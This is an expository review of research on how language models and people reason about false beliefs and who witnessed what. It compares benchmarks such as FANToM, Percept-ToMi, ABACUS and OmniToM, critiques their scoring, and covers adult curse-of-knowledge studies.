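Yi and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on three benchmarks. The questions in MMToM-QA are about what a person moving around a home believes or is looking for. MuMA-ToM involves several people who act and talk, and FANToM consists of conversations. They also tested two ablations, or versions with one part removed. In the first, the model got the list of actions but no verified trace. In the second, it had to write the rules itself.

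| GPT-4o's accuracy (%) | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning from the story | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| PDDL-MIND, model writes the rules | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| PDDL-MIND, no verification | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Full PDDL-MIND | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 or 78.5 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

The paper gives the full system's FANToM score as 80.0 in its main results and 78.5 in its comparison of models. Yi and colleagues describe 80.0 as an average over two types of question and 78.5 as an average over three. But GPT-4o's scores on those two types are 72.9 and 76.6, which can't average to 80.0. Kimi-K2-Instruct, another model tested, has a FANToM average of exactly 80.0, so the number may have come from the wrong row. The effect of verification on FANToM is 5.3 points if the full system's score is 80.0, or 3.8 points if it is 78.5.

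Turning the story into a list of actions improved scores more than verification did on all three benchmarks. It added 16 points on MMToM-QA, 38 on MuMA-ToM and 29 on FANToM, compared with 11, 9 and at most 5 for verification. But the extra structure only helps if it is reliable. With an older method in which the model itself describes the successive states of the world, GPT-4o scored 36.0% on MMToM-QA, well below its score when given the original story.

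The researchers also inspected 40 of the full system's failures with GPT-4o, 20 each from MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM and none from FANToM. They attributed 13 to parsing or tracking and 27 to reasoning about beliefs or counterfactuals. In one parsing failure, the model treated a kitchen cabinet as a room, so the program blocked the character from opening it and the trace ended there. In Karen's story, one of the reasoning failures, the trace correctly shows that she saw the chips and left them there, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

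Reasoning errors outnumber the others by two to one among the errors that remained after the system had helped with parsing and tracking. About 12% of answers were still wrong, so Yi and colleagues estimate that reasoning errors affect about 8% of all questions. They conclude that models lose marks on the benchmarks mostly for poor parsing and state tracking, and much less for poor reasoning about beliefs.

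### How much of the gain is really tracking

The problem with this conclusion is that the trace lists what each character has seen and heard, as well as the state of the world. Working out who had access to an event is a large part of a false-belief task, and the program has already done much of it. This is clearest in FANToM, where some questions ask who knows a piece of information and the trace lists who heard each remark. GPT-4o's score on these questions rose from 27.1% to 72.9% with the trace, but this doesn't show that it had lost track of the world without it.

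A fairer test would give the model a trace of where everyone and everything was, and leave it to work out who saw or heard what. Neither ablation does this. Yi and colleagues do acknowledge another limit, that some of the gain may come from how well their rules fit these benchmarks.

The scores for each type of question also complicate the researchers' conclusion. GPT-4o answered 85.3% of MMToM-QA's belief questions correctly from the original story and 91.0% with the trace. On questions about what someone was looking for, its score rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. The trace therefore removed about three-quarters of the errors about goals, but only about two-fifths of the errors about beliefs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve on the belief questions, scoring 93.3% without the trace and 92.7% with it. The MuMA-ToM results fit the conclusion better, since GPT-4o's score on belief questions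 there rose from 57.8% to 88.7%, but that trace also includes what each character saw and heard.

GPT-4o can do better than these results suggest. *Who Knows What* (2026) tests a method that restricts the evidence to one character's perspective. GPT-4o reached 95.0% on MMToM-QA and 92.6% on MuMA-ToM with this method, and the newer GPT-5.4 reached 95.5% and 94.6%. GPT-4o's weakest category on MuMA-ToM was people's social goals, at 84.3%, compared with 96.7% for beliefs.

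Most of GPT-4o's errors on these benchmarks disappear when it has a good record of what happened and who witnessed it. Many were not errors about beliefs, and nobody has yet measured how many of the rest come only from failing to keep track of events.

### Facts and beliefs during training

If reasoning about beliefs depends on following events, a model should learn to report the facts of a story before it learns to reason about beliefs. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They used copies of models saved at different points in training, from two openly available families, Olmo2 and Pythia.

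In one of their stories, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The text stops at "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "garage" and "fridge". In other versions, David watches the move, or he goes to get the wine in the last sentence, which doesn't mention what he thinks. Separate items test plain facts, such as where the wine was at the start and who moved it.

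The largest Olmo2 model, with 13 billion parameters, generally learned the facts earlier and answered questions about them more accurately. It could report where the wine was at the start and at the end, and that Marta had moved it. But it tended to wrongly name Marta when asked who had put the wine in its first location, even though it was fairly good at predicting David's false belief. It also didn't reliably distinguish between the two characters' beliefs. When David hadn't seen the move, the model leaned towards "garage" for Marta as well, although she had put the wine in the fridge herself.

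The word "thinks" pushed the model towards the old location whether or not David knew about the new one. Compared with a sentence that only had him going to get the wine, one that said what he "thinks" lowered the model's average accuracy over the main stage of training from 78% to 50% when he had watched the move, and raised it from 30% to 68% when he hadn't. ExploreToM's uninteresting questions could trigger the same bias, though the models tested here are much smaller than GPT-4o and were completing sentences, not answering questions.

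## Working out what each actor saw, heard or missed

To work out what each actor believes, a reader applying the update rule needs to know both what happened and O_t, the set of witnesses to each event. In the story of the key, a reader may know that Anna moved it from the drawer to the jar but fail to notice that Ben had just left. A reader may wrongly answer that Ben believes "jar" either because they think he saw the move or because they know he missed it but answer from the facts anyway.

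### Scoring access and belief separately

To tell these errors apart, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, took existing test items and listed who witnessed what each sentence describes. They could then test *perception inference* by asking a model who witnessed each event, and *perception-to-belief inference* by giving the model the correct list and asking what somebody believes.

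Their first dataset, Percept-ToMi, has 600 questions from ToMi, half about true beliefs and half about false ones. Here is a paraphrase of most of one story, showing who witnessed what each sentence describes.

| What the sentence describes | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Lucas joins Ella in the cellar | Ella, Lucas |
| Benjamin goes onto the porch | Benjamin |
| There are boots in the cellar cupboard | Ella, Lucas |
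| Lucas leaves the cellar | Ella, Lucas |
| Benjamin leaves the porch | Benjamin |
| Ella has a liking for a sweatshirt | Ella |
| Lucas goes onto the porch | Lucas |
| Ella takes the boots from the cupboard and puts them in the pantry | Ella |

Lucas missed the last event, so he should look for the boots in the cupboard. An unspoken opinion, such as Ella's liking for the sweatshirt, has only one witness, the person who holds it. The program that drafted the witness lists had counted everyone in the room for these opinions, and Jung and colleagues corrected the lists by hand.

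The second dataset, Percept-FANToM, uses conversations from FANToM, the benchmark in which people join and leave. The annotators count a person as hearing everything from their first words to their final goodbye. Some people join by remarking on how interesting the conversation sounds, so they must have heard some of it already. The annotators still count from when the person first speaks, because the text doesn't show how much they heard before that.

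On average, eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, correctly named the witnesses for 78% of sentences in Percept-ToMi and 93% of utterances in Percept-FANToM. Two weak models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, lowered the Percept-ToMi average. The other six did about equally well whether or not an actor had missed the crucial event.

The researchers then gave the models the correct list of witnesses for every sentence and asked the original belief questions. These are the averages over the eight models.

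| Questions | Score from the story alone (%) | Score with correct witness lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi, true belief | 71 | 83 |
| ToMi, false belief | 50 | 52 |
| FANToM, true belief | 8 | 10 |
| FANToM, false belief | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The lists contain what a reader needs to work out a false belief, but they hardly improved accuracy on false-belief questions and sometimes reduced it. Llama-3-70B's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions fell from 80% to 32%, while its accuracy on the true-belief controls rose from 45% to 81%. The model had apparently switched from favouring the old location to favouring the current one, without getting better at distinguishing the two kinds of story.

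Jung and colleagues conclude that models are good at inferring what others perceive and poor at inferring beliefs from it. The FANToM scores exaggerate this contrast because the two steps are scored differently. A model gets credit for each utterance whose audience it names correctly, but it gets credit for beliefs only if it correctly answers every question in a set about the same fact. A model that names the audience correctly for 97% of utterances would get all 14 in a typical short conversation right only about 65% of the time, if its errors were independent.

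The models also had to answer the belief questions without explaining their reasoning, which caused some of the difficulty. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its score on FANToM's false-belief sets rose from 1.7% to 24.1%.

### Removing what the actor missed

Since the models could name witnesses but made little use of them, Jung and colleagues let a program take over part of the work. Their method, PercepToM, has three steps:

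1. The model lists the witnesses to each sentence or utterance.
2. A simple program deletes everything that the actor in question did not witness, according to the model's list.
3. The model answers the question from the remaining text.

In the text that remains for Lucas, the boots are in the cupboard and there is no mention of the pantry. The model then has no more information about the boots than Lucas does, so it can answer by reporting where they are in that text.

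With PercepToM, GPT-4o's score on FANToM's false-belief sets rose from 1.7% to 56.6%, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 1.7% to 30.6%. GPT-4 Turbo also answered every false-belief question in ToMi correctly. Other models gained much less on FANToM. Llama-3-70B went from 0.6% to 14.7%, and Mixtral only from 1.5% to 3.5%. PercepToM didn't always beat step-by-step reasoning. On ToMi's true-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 66% with PercepToM and 73% when it reasoned step by step.

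The gain came from removing the text that the actor had missed. When GPT-4o had the correct witness lists but could still see the whole conversation, it solved 0.6% of FANToM's false-belief sets. With the same lists and the missed utterances deleted, it solved 57.1%. It solved almost as many, 56.6%, with its own lists, so its mistakes about who heard what made little difference.

### FANToM's conversations

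Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built *FANToM* from conversations because they worried that stories give too much away. A narrator may write that Carlos didn't see what happened and so doesn't know where the apple is, which leaves nothing to infer. In a conversation, the only clue that somebody missed something may be that they went to get coffee.

The benchmark has 256 conversations, written by a language model and checked by people, with three kinds of questions about them. In one conversation, Linda, David, Sally and Kailey are talking about pets. Kailey leaves to get coffee, and David and Sally learn that Linda has a golden retriever before Kailey comes back.

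| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey does not know the breed |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to the question "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |

The model answers the belief question twice, once by choosing between two answers and once in its own words. For the other two kinds of question, it has to list everyone who knows the fact and also answer yes or no for each person. Answerability questions don't state the fact, so the model has to find it before working out who heard it.

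Kailey has no idea what breed the dog is, which is different from being mistaken about it. Jung and colleagues call this a false-belief scenario, but many of FANToM's items test whether a model recognises a character's ignorance, not whether it can keep an outdated belief in mind.

Some items attribute a specific belief to the person who was away. In one, while Gina is away, Anna says she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina then returns and hears Anna say that energetic songs get her going. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with music. This is a reasonable guess about Gina, but it goes beyond the update rule because Gina has to infer it from a later remark.

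A model gets credit for a fact on FANToM's joint score, *All*, only if it chooses the right belief, gives both lists correctly and answers every yes-or-no question about the fact correctly. A stricter version, *All\**, also includes the open question.

In 2023, the best version of GPT-4 chose the right belief 73% of the time, but got only 38% of the answerability lists and 36% of the information-access lists right. Its All score was 12.3%. The belief question is easier to get right by luck, since guessing gives 50%, while a list counts only if it includes everyone it should and no one else. But Kim and colleagues also see the gap as a sign of "illusory" theory of mind, since all the questions depend on who was there when Linda's dog came up.

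When models got the lists wrong, they more often included someone who had missed the information than left out someone who had heard it. Asking them to think step by step made wrong inclusions rarer but, for most models, made wrong omissions more common. It also raised GPT-4's All score to 26.6%. Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model from Google, reached 53.7% after further training on other FANToM conversations.

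### What the human score measures

People scored 87.5%, but later papers disagree about what this number means. In Kim and colleagues' results, it is the human All score. People got 93.8% of the belief questions right and 90.6% of each kind of list, so their average over individual questions would be 91.7%. Yi and colleagues instead describe 87.5% as the average over individual questions and write that people do noticeably worse on All. They compare it with PDDL-MIND's 80.0%, which is an average over individual questions.

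The 87.5% score comes from a small test in which eleven volunteers, all computer science students, together answered 32 sets of questions, with one student per set. They got every question right in 28 of the sets.

The human participants also had fewer questions to get right than the models did. Each human set had only three, because Kim and colleagues thought it redundant to ask people the yes-or-no questions after the lists. A model had to answer those three and a series of yes-or-no questions, and a wrong answer to any of them meant failing the set. The human score is therefore a somewhat generous estimate of how people would do on the full test.

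### Newer models on FANToM

The first models trained to reason at length before answering did not clearly do better than older ones. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared both kinds on 64 FANToM conversations. GPT-4o's All score was 11.1% without step-by-step reasoning and 40.7% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 37.9%, and OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o3-mini never scored above 1.9%.

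de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, looked at the same results and came to a more favourable view. They point out that most reasoning models outscored most others, and by more on FANToM than on other benchmarks. They suggest that reasoning makes a model more consistent, which counts for a lot when one wrong answer spoils a set. This fits R1 but not o3-mini, and they have no satisfactory explanation for the low scores of the smaller reasoning models.

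The 2025 paper also tested a method that has a model go through a conversation step by step, writing down what one person perceived and then several guesses about what that person thinks. Leaving out the perception notes lowered the All score by 17 points for GPT-4o, 9 for Llama 3.3 and 21 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Together with Jung and colleagues' results, this suggests that these models could work out who had perceived what, but often didn't unless told to.

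A 2026 rerun tested newer models on a sample of 174 sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 67.4% on All, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. They did best on the two-option belief question, but their scores on the lists were still well below people's.

This is a large improvement on GPT-4's 12.3%, but they are not strictly comparable because the marking changed. The original benchmark marked answers by searching for phrases such as "does not know" and by measuring how similar an open answer was to each of two reference answers. In the rerun, another language model, GPT-5.4 nano, marked the answers. Simple pattern-matching can reject a correct answer with unexpected wording, so some of the improvement may come from the new marker. GPT-4's 26.6% with step-by-step reasoning may also be a fairer comparison, since newer models usually reason before they answer.

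The size of the gap between GPT-5.5 and humans is also uncertain. The 20-point gap is probably not due to chance, but with only 32 human sets and 174 for GPT-5.5, a rough calculation suggests the true gap could be anywhere from 7 to 33 points. The students' sets were shorter, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

### Latecomers, witnesses and a mistaken greeting

The rerun's wrong answers included two opposite mistakes about who had access to information. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about this, on the grounds that Josue had told the group. It correctly recalled what Josue said but did not account for who was in the group at the time.

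GPT-5.5 made the other mistake when judging a conversation between Cheyenne, Jada and Cash. Tatianna joins them and describes how she has used her own hard experiences to help others, and Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash is there for all of this, but GPT-5.5 required an explicit sign that Cash had taken it in. The same requirement led models to leave people off lists fairly often, as step-by-step reasoning had done in 2023.

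FANToM's rule treats everyone in the conversation as having heard and understood everything, which makes GPT-5.5's answer wrong. The rule is a sensible default for small talk, but a person who is present can still miss what is said. They may be looking at a phone, as in some of ExploreToM's stories, or may not know the language being spoken, as in some scenes in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026).

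In another item, the answer key is doubtful. Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The answer in the key is no, because Nina wasn't there when he explained it. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to think that Nina is Elena, who was there.

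The model's answer is at least as good as the official one. What Collin thinks this woman knows depends on who he thinks she is, but the benchmark records only who was actually present. A model can therefore be marked wrong on an item like this for an answer that fits the conversation better than the official one. The mix-up probably arose because Kim and colleagues produced the conversations with an instruction that anyone joining "comes back after leaving", so a newcomer could easily end up announcing a return. People checked the conversations for coherence but missed at least this error.

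### Pairing a fact someone heard with one they missed

A model can do well on questions about people who were present by always answering "knows", and on questions about people who were absent by always answering "doesn't know". *ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, November 2026) controlled for this by asking about two facts for the same person in FANToM conversations, one that the person had heard and one that the person had missed. A model that always answers "knows" gets half of these questions right but never both in a pair.

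They tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Kimi K3 on FANToM | Single questions (%) | Both questions in a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Information access | 73.0 | 50 |
| Answerability | 73.5 | 52 |
| Belief | 84.5 | 70 |

If Kimi K3's errors on the two facts were unrelated, it would get 53%, 54% and 71% of the pairs right. The actual scores are close to this, so it wasn't relying much on a blanket assumption that people know things or that they don't. It was wrong about people's access to the facts in more than a quarter of cases.

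Access was harder than belief here, in apparent conflict with the 2024 results, but the two tests measure different kinds of access. Jung and colleagues asked who was present for a single utterance. Wang and Zang asked whether a person has a piece of information. That information may be spread over several remarks or come up again after the person returns, so a model has to combine many small judgements about who heard what.

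Wang and Zang's main interest was in splitting the work. They had Kimi K3 write short programs that put simple questions to a much smaller model, Kev-4B, and calculate the final answer from its replies. One program, written for BigToM, asks what an actor believed at first, what is true at the end, and whether the actor noticed the change. The score for a possible answer a is

s(a) = (1 − w) p₀(a) + w p₁(a),

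where p₀(a) is the probability that the actor believed a at first, p₁(a) is the probability that a is true now, and w is the probability that the actor noticed the change. If w is 1, the actor believes the truth, and if w is 0, the old belief stays. This is the update rule again, except that the program can be unsure whether the actor is in O_t. In one story, Tanya sees a low tide, an earthquake raises the water, and she notices. The small model gives w a high value, so the program answers that she believes the tide is high.

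With programs written for FANToM, Kev-4B's accuracy on belief questions rose from 61.0% to 89.5%, better than Kimi K3 did by reasoning through each question itself. Kev-4B's accuracy on information access rose only from 57.5% to 71.1%. A fixed procedure can therefore handle much of the reasoning in the belief questions, but it still needs a model to judge what each person found out, and neither model did this reliably.

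### Asking for every belief, not just one

All these tests score answers to questions a tester picked. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) instead has models write out the beliefs of every relevant actor in a story. It illustrates the reason with a familiar plot in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet wrongly attribute to Bob the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob saw nothing to suggest this, but asking where he will look won't reveal the mistake.

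OmniToM uses 895 short stories from an earlier benchmark, ToMBench. In the first task, a model lists the facts of the story, then what each actor believes about the world, and then what the actors believe about one another's beliefs. In the second, it gets a ready-made list of beliefs and labels each one in seven ways, including whether the belief is true, how the actor came to hold it, and whether the information is private, shared or public.

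To score the first task, another model compares the list with a reference list and decides which entries mean the same thing. An entry can match several entries in the other list if it combines their content. *Precision*, P, is the share of the model's entries that match something in the reference list. *Recall*, R, is the share of the reference entries that the model found. The score combines them:

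F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

In one example, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that her colleague Xiao Li occupies. All six entries in a model's list match the reference list, but the model's list leaves out one of the six reference entries, which says that the two are colleagues. Its precision is 1, its recall is 5/6, and its F₁ is about 91%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average F₁, at 61.63%. Models were better at listing a story's facts than particular actors' beliefs. In the labelling task, knowledge access was one of the hardest categories. The ten models scored between 56% and 75% on it, whereas the best accuracy over all seven categories was 86%. Most models had particular trouble recognising that information was shared. Some of these errors may come more from confusing "shared" with "public" than from misjudging who knew what, so the scores don't directly measure mistakes about who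 witnessed an event.

By 2026, stories in which an actor misses a change were no longer the hardest for models, and were often among the easier ones. Models had more trouble listing what people believed when someone was hinting or being sarcastic. In ToMi-style stories an actor is either in the room or not, but some listeners may understand a hint that others miss.

Bawatneh and colleagues also compared the lists with the models' answers to ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly even though its list wrongly said that a character knew about an event that happened while they were away. The model could then fail a question about that character and event. These individual examples show that correct answers can hide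 errors about what characters witnessed, but they don't show how often this happens.

The scores depend heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5, which judged whether entries matched. People had also written lists for 21 stories, and Claude's lists reached an F₁ of only 72.88% against those. Lists identical to the human ones could therefore score well below 100% on the benchmark. GPT-5 agreed with people on 88% of matching decisions.

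When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3, which agreed with people less often, every model's F₁ rose by 14 to 19 points. Replacing Claude's reference lists with another model's raised the scores by 2 to 7 points. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same both times. OmniToM can therefore give a fair idea of which models are better at writing out beliefs, but a score of 61.63% doesn't mean Gemini found about three-fifths of the beliefs that a careful human reader would.

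## Confusing what is true with what an actor believes

A reader can know where the marble is and whether Sally saw it being moved, and still answer the question about Sally wrongly. If she was out of the room, the wrong answer is "in the box", the true-state error. If she watched the move, the wrong answer is "in the basket", which treats her as if she had missed it. A tester who uses only one version of the story can't catch the other version's mistake, and will give full marks to a reader who always makes it.

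### Scoring the two versions as a pair

Suppose a test pairs every false-belief story with its true-belief control, and every answer is either the object's original place or its current one. Take a reader who ignores who saw the move, and let q be the probability that this reader names the original place. The reader gets a share q of the false-belief stories right and a share 1 − q of the controls, so the average is

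(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 50%,

whatever q is. To solve a pair, the reader has to name the original place in one story and the current place in the other. If the two answers are independent, this happens with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 25% and reaches 25% only when q is one half.

| How the reader answers | False-belief stories right (%) | Controls right (%) | Average (%) | Pairs solved (%) |
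|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the original place | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Always the current place | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Original place four times in five | 80 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| At random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| According to what the actor saw | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adding the two scores and subtracting 100 separates a reader's habits from its sensitivity to what the actor saw. The result is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the reader names the original place when the actor missed the move and how often it does so when the actor saw it. A reader that ignores what the actor saw gets zero. When Jung and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the correct witness lists, its two scores moved in opposite directions, and the result fell from 25 to 13.

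Pairs don't expose the shortcut that some young children used with Maxi's chocolate, which only a third container reveals.

The opposite error, treating a well-informed actor as mistaken, sometimes seems to come from recognising the type of story. de Haan and colleagues found an example in a model's written reasoning about an altered story. The model called the story a "classic false belief task" and wrongly concluded that a man called Adu didn't know a flower had been moved. de Haan and colleagues argue that the real difficulty is that a reader has to picture the scene to see how this story differs from the classic one. The model may also have been repeating an answer from its training data, since a model that can't picture the scene has little but the familiar pattern to go on.

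### The curse of knowledge in adults

Adults rarely fail Sally's test outright, but psychologists have looked for a milder version of the true-state error in them. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how much others know about it, a bias called the *curse of knowledge*. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) tested whether this bias also affects reasoning about false beliefs.

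The 155 participants, all Yale undergraduates, read about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all four containers so that the red one stands where the blue one used to be. The students estimated the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Some read only that the violin went into "another container". A second group read that it went into the red one, and a third that it went into the purple one, which didn't end up in the blue one's old spot.

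| What the students knew | Blue, where Vicki left it (%) | Red, now in the blue one's old spot (%) | Purple (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violin has moved | 71 | 23 | 2 |
| It is in the red container | 59 | 34 | 3 |
| It is in the purple container | 73 | 19 | 6 |

Students who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 11 points more than students who didn't know where it was (d = 0.47, about half a standard deviation). Knowing that it was in the purple container made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' own knowledge distorts their judgement when they can think of a reason the other person might act in line with it. Here, Vicki might go to the red container because it stands where she left her violin.

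Later studies found a much smaller effect. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven experiments with 3,074 people in total and estimated the effect at d = 0.20. A study would need 394 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably, and Birch and Bloom had about 50. Across the seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in the red container did not significantly lower people's ratings of the correct answer, the blue container.

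One of the seven experiments also raises doubts about what the task measures. People gave the red container 22% when they didn't know where the violin was and 33% when they knew it was in the red one. But they also gave it 31% when they knew the violin was in the purple one. They gave it 29% in a version where Denise rearranges the containers and the story never mentions her touching the violin. Knowing that the violin was in the red container can't explain the last two ratings.

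Two replications at Stanford also found no significant effect. Bridgers and Frank, in *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'*, tested 225 adults. Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'*, analysed answers from 374 students, who gave the red container a 24% chance when they knew the violin was there and 20% when they didn't know where it was. Abutto combined these two studies with the original and a third, smaller replication, and estimated the effect at about 5 percentage points. The bias may also come from uncertainty. Samuel (2023), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, used a similar story about a ball and four boxes. In one experiment, people who knew only that the ball had moved gave higher chances to the boxes the story never mentioned than people who knew where the ball was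 did. Samuel suggests that such biases arise more when people are unsure and have to deliberate.

Adults take longer to report a false belief than to report the truth. But they also take longer to report a *true* belief, and they are often slower on both kinds of question when belief and reality differ. O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, point out that only a further delay, specific to belief questions in false-belief stories, would be evidence of a pull towards one's own knowledge. They looked for this pull by tracking mouse movements. Participants watched someone gain a true or a false belief about where some keys were, then moved the mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two answers in the top corners. If the true location attracted them, their path to the right answer should have bent towards it. Three experiments found no evidence of this pull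 in the paths, response times or errors.

O'Connor and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people mark where someone will search along a continuous strip. Adults' marks tend to lie a little closer to the object's true location than they should. When the researchers excluded people who had marked a completely wrong place, the bias was no longer statistically significant among adults under 65. The bias had come mostly from a few people making the full true-state error rather than from everyone making a small one.

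Knowing the answer seems to affect children more than adults. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues, 2021) reports that young children were as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task that didn't require them to overcome the curse of knowledge. A language model that names the true location therefore resembles a three-year-old more than an adult, whose estimate shifts by a few points at most.

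### How much of this people could learn from text

Children often hear people talk about what others think and want, and some psychologists believe this is partly how they learn to reason about beliefs. Language models can be used to test how much of this ability a learner can get from exposure to language. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave a set of false-belief passages to 41 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and examine. They compared the models' answers with those of 613 people, who each read one passage.

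The passages include the story of David's wine, which Rivière and colleagues also used. There are twelve stories, each in 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. The versions differ in four ways:

- whether the actor is there when the object moves;
- whether the last sentence says what the actor "thinks" or where the actor looks;
- which of the two places the passage mentions first;
- which of them it mentions last.

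Every passage mentions both places twice. A model that just repeats the latest place, or the more frequent one, therefore gains nothing.

As Rivière and colleagues did, the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places as endings:

log odds = log p(original place) − log p(current place).

Positive log odds mean the model favours the original place, which is right if the actor was away during the move and wrong if the actor was there. In 14 of the 41 models, the actor's presence had a statistically reliable effect on the log odds, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, compared with 74.5% for the best models and 82.7% for people. By the measure above, the average model named the original place 13 points more often when the actor had missed the move, the best model 49 points more often, and people about 65.

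Accuracy was about 8 points higher for each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Once size was accounted for, neither the amount of training text nor *instruction tuning*, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made a reliable difference. But the best results came from versions of Olmo2 with 13 billion parameters, which did better than Olmo2 with 32 billion. Trott and colleagues also ran seven bigger models, including versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. All seven responded to whether the actor was there, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat the best of the smaller models.

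When the researchers asked the instruction-tuned models direct questions instead of having them complete sentences, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve. Sentence completion therefore seems to have put these models at little disadvantage, even though they have learned to answer questions.

The verb in the last sentence affected both people's and models' answers. People's odds of naming the original place were about 2.8 times as high with "thinks" as with "looks for", whether or not the actor had seen the move. The median model's odds were 2.9 times as high, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect. A likely reason is that "John thinks the book is in the box" hints that the book isn't there, since a speaker who agreed with John could have said that he knows it. If writers mostly use "thinks" when the belief is doubtful or false, a model can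 learn this association from text.

The word "thinks" can raise a model's score on false-belief questions while lowering its score on the controls, as it did for the model that Rivière and colleagues studied. This is a reason to be careful with any test that asks only about false beliefs and always asks what somebody "thinks".

Trott and colleagues then tested how well the models' probabilities accounted for people's answers. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation in those answers from passage to passage. For all 41 models, adding whether David saw the move made people's answers much easier to predict than using the model's probabilities alone, so patterns in text, as these models learned them, don't produce people's full response to what David saw. Patterns in text could be enough to produce people's response to the word "thinks", because the size of that effect in people fell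 in the middle of the range for the models.

These models were trained on far more text than any person reads, which suggests that people learn about beliefs from something besides language, or learn much more from less of it. But the limit may lie in these particular models, and a stronger one might learn more from the same text. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, which might well do better, because their makers don't disclose how they trained them, so a high score wouldn't show what can be learned from text alone.

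### When the mistaken person is the user

In all the tests so far, the reader has to work out the belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) removes that step in part of its benchmark, KaBLE, which has 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. A speaker writes "I believe that", followed by a claim, and then asks whether they believe it. The prompt contains the answer, and the model doesn't have to track who saw what. The world state is a fact about the real world, which the model has to know from its training. If the claim is false and the model answers no, it has made a true-state error in about the simplest setting possible.

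*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a Nature Asia press release, summarises a study of 24 models published in a journal in November 2025. It classes GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and all later models as newer models. Models often confused what is true with what someone believes. They answered 54.4% of questions about the speaker's own beliefs correctly, compared with 80.7% when the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that".

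| | Older models (%) | Newer models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judging true statements | 84.8 | 91.1 |
| Correctly judging false statements | 71.5 | 91.5 |
| Drop when "I believe" introduces a false claim, not a true one | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Drop when "Mary believes" introduces a false claim, not a true one | 15.5 | 1.6 |

When the models got the speaker's belief wrong, they tended to correct the claim instead of acknowledging that the speaker believed it. Correcting it is often useful, but a psychiatrist recording what a patient believes needs the belief itself. A model could do both by confirming that the user believes the claim and adding that it is false.

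### A failure to represent beliefs, or a habit of correcting them

One explanation is that these models can't distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Another is that they can, but they correct a false belief stated with "I believe" because their makers trained them to correct falsehoods. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that training for factual accuracy may be responsible.

The scores for Mary support the second explanation. A model that couldn't represent a false belief should fail no matter who holds it, yet the newer models handled Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones. From the older models to the newer ones, accuracy on false statements rose by 20 points and Mary's penalty nearly disappeared, but the speaker's penalty hardly changed. A habit of correcting people would plausibly apply mainly to the person the model is talking to.

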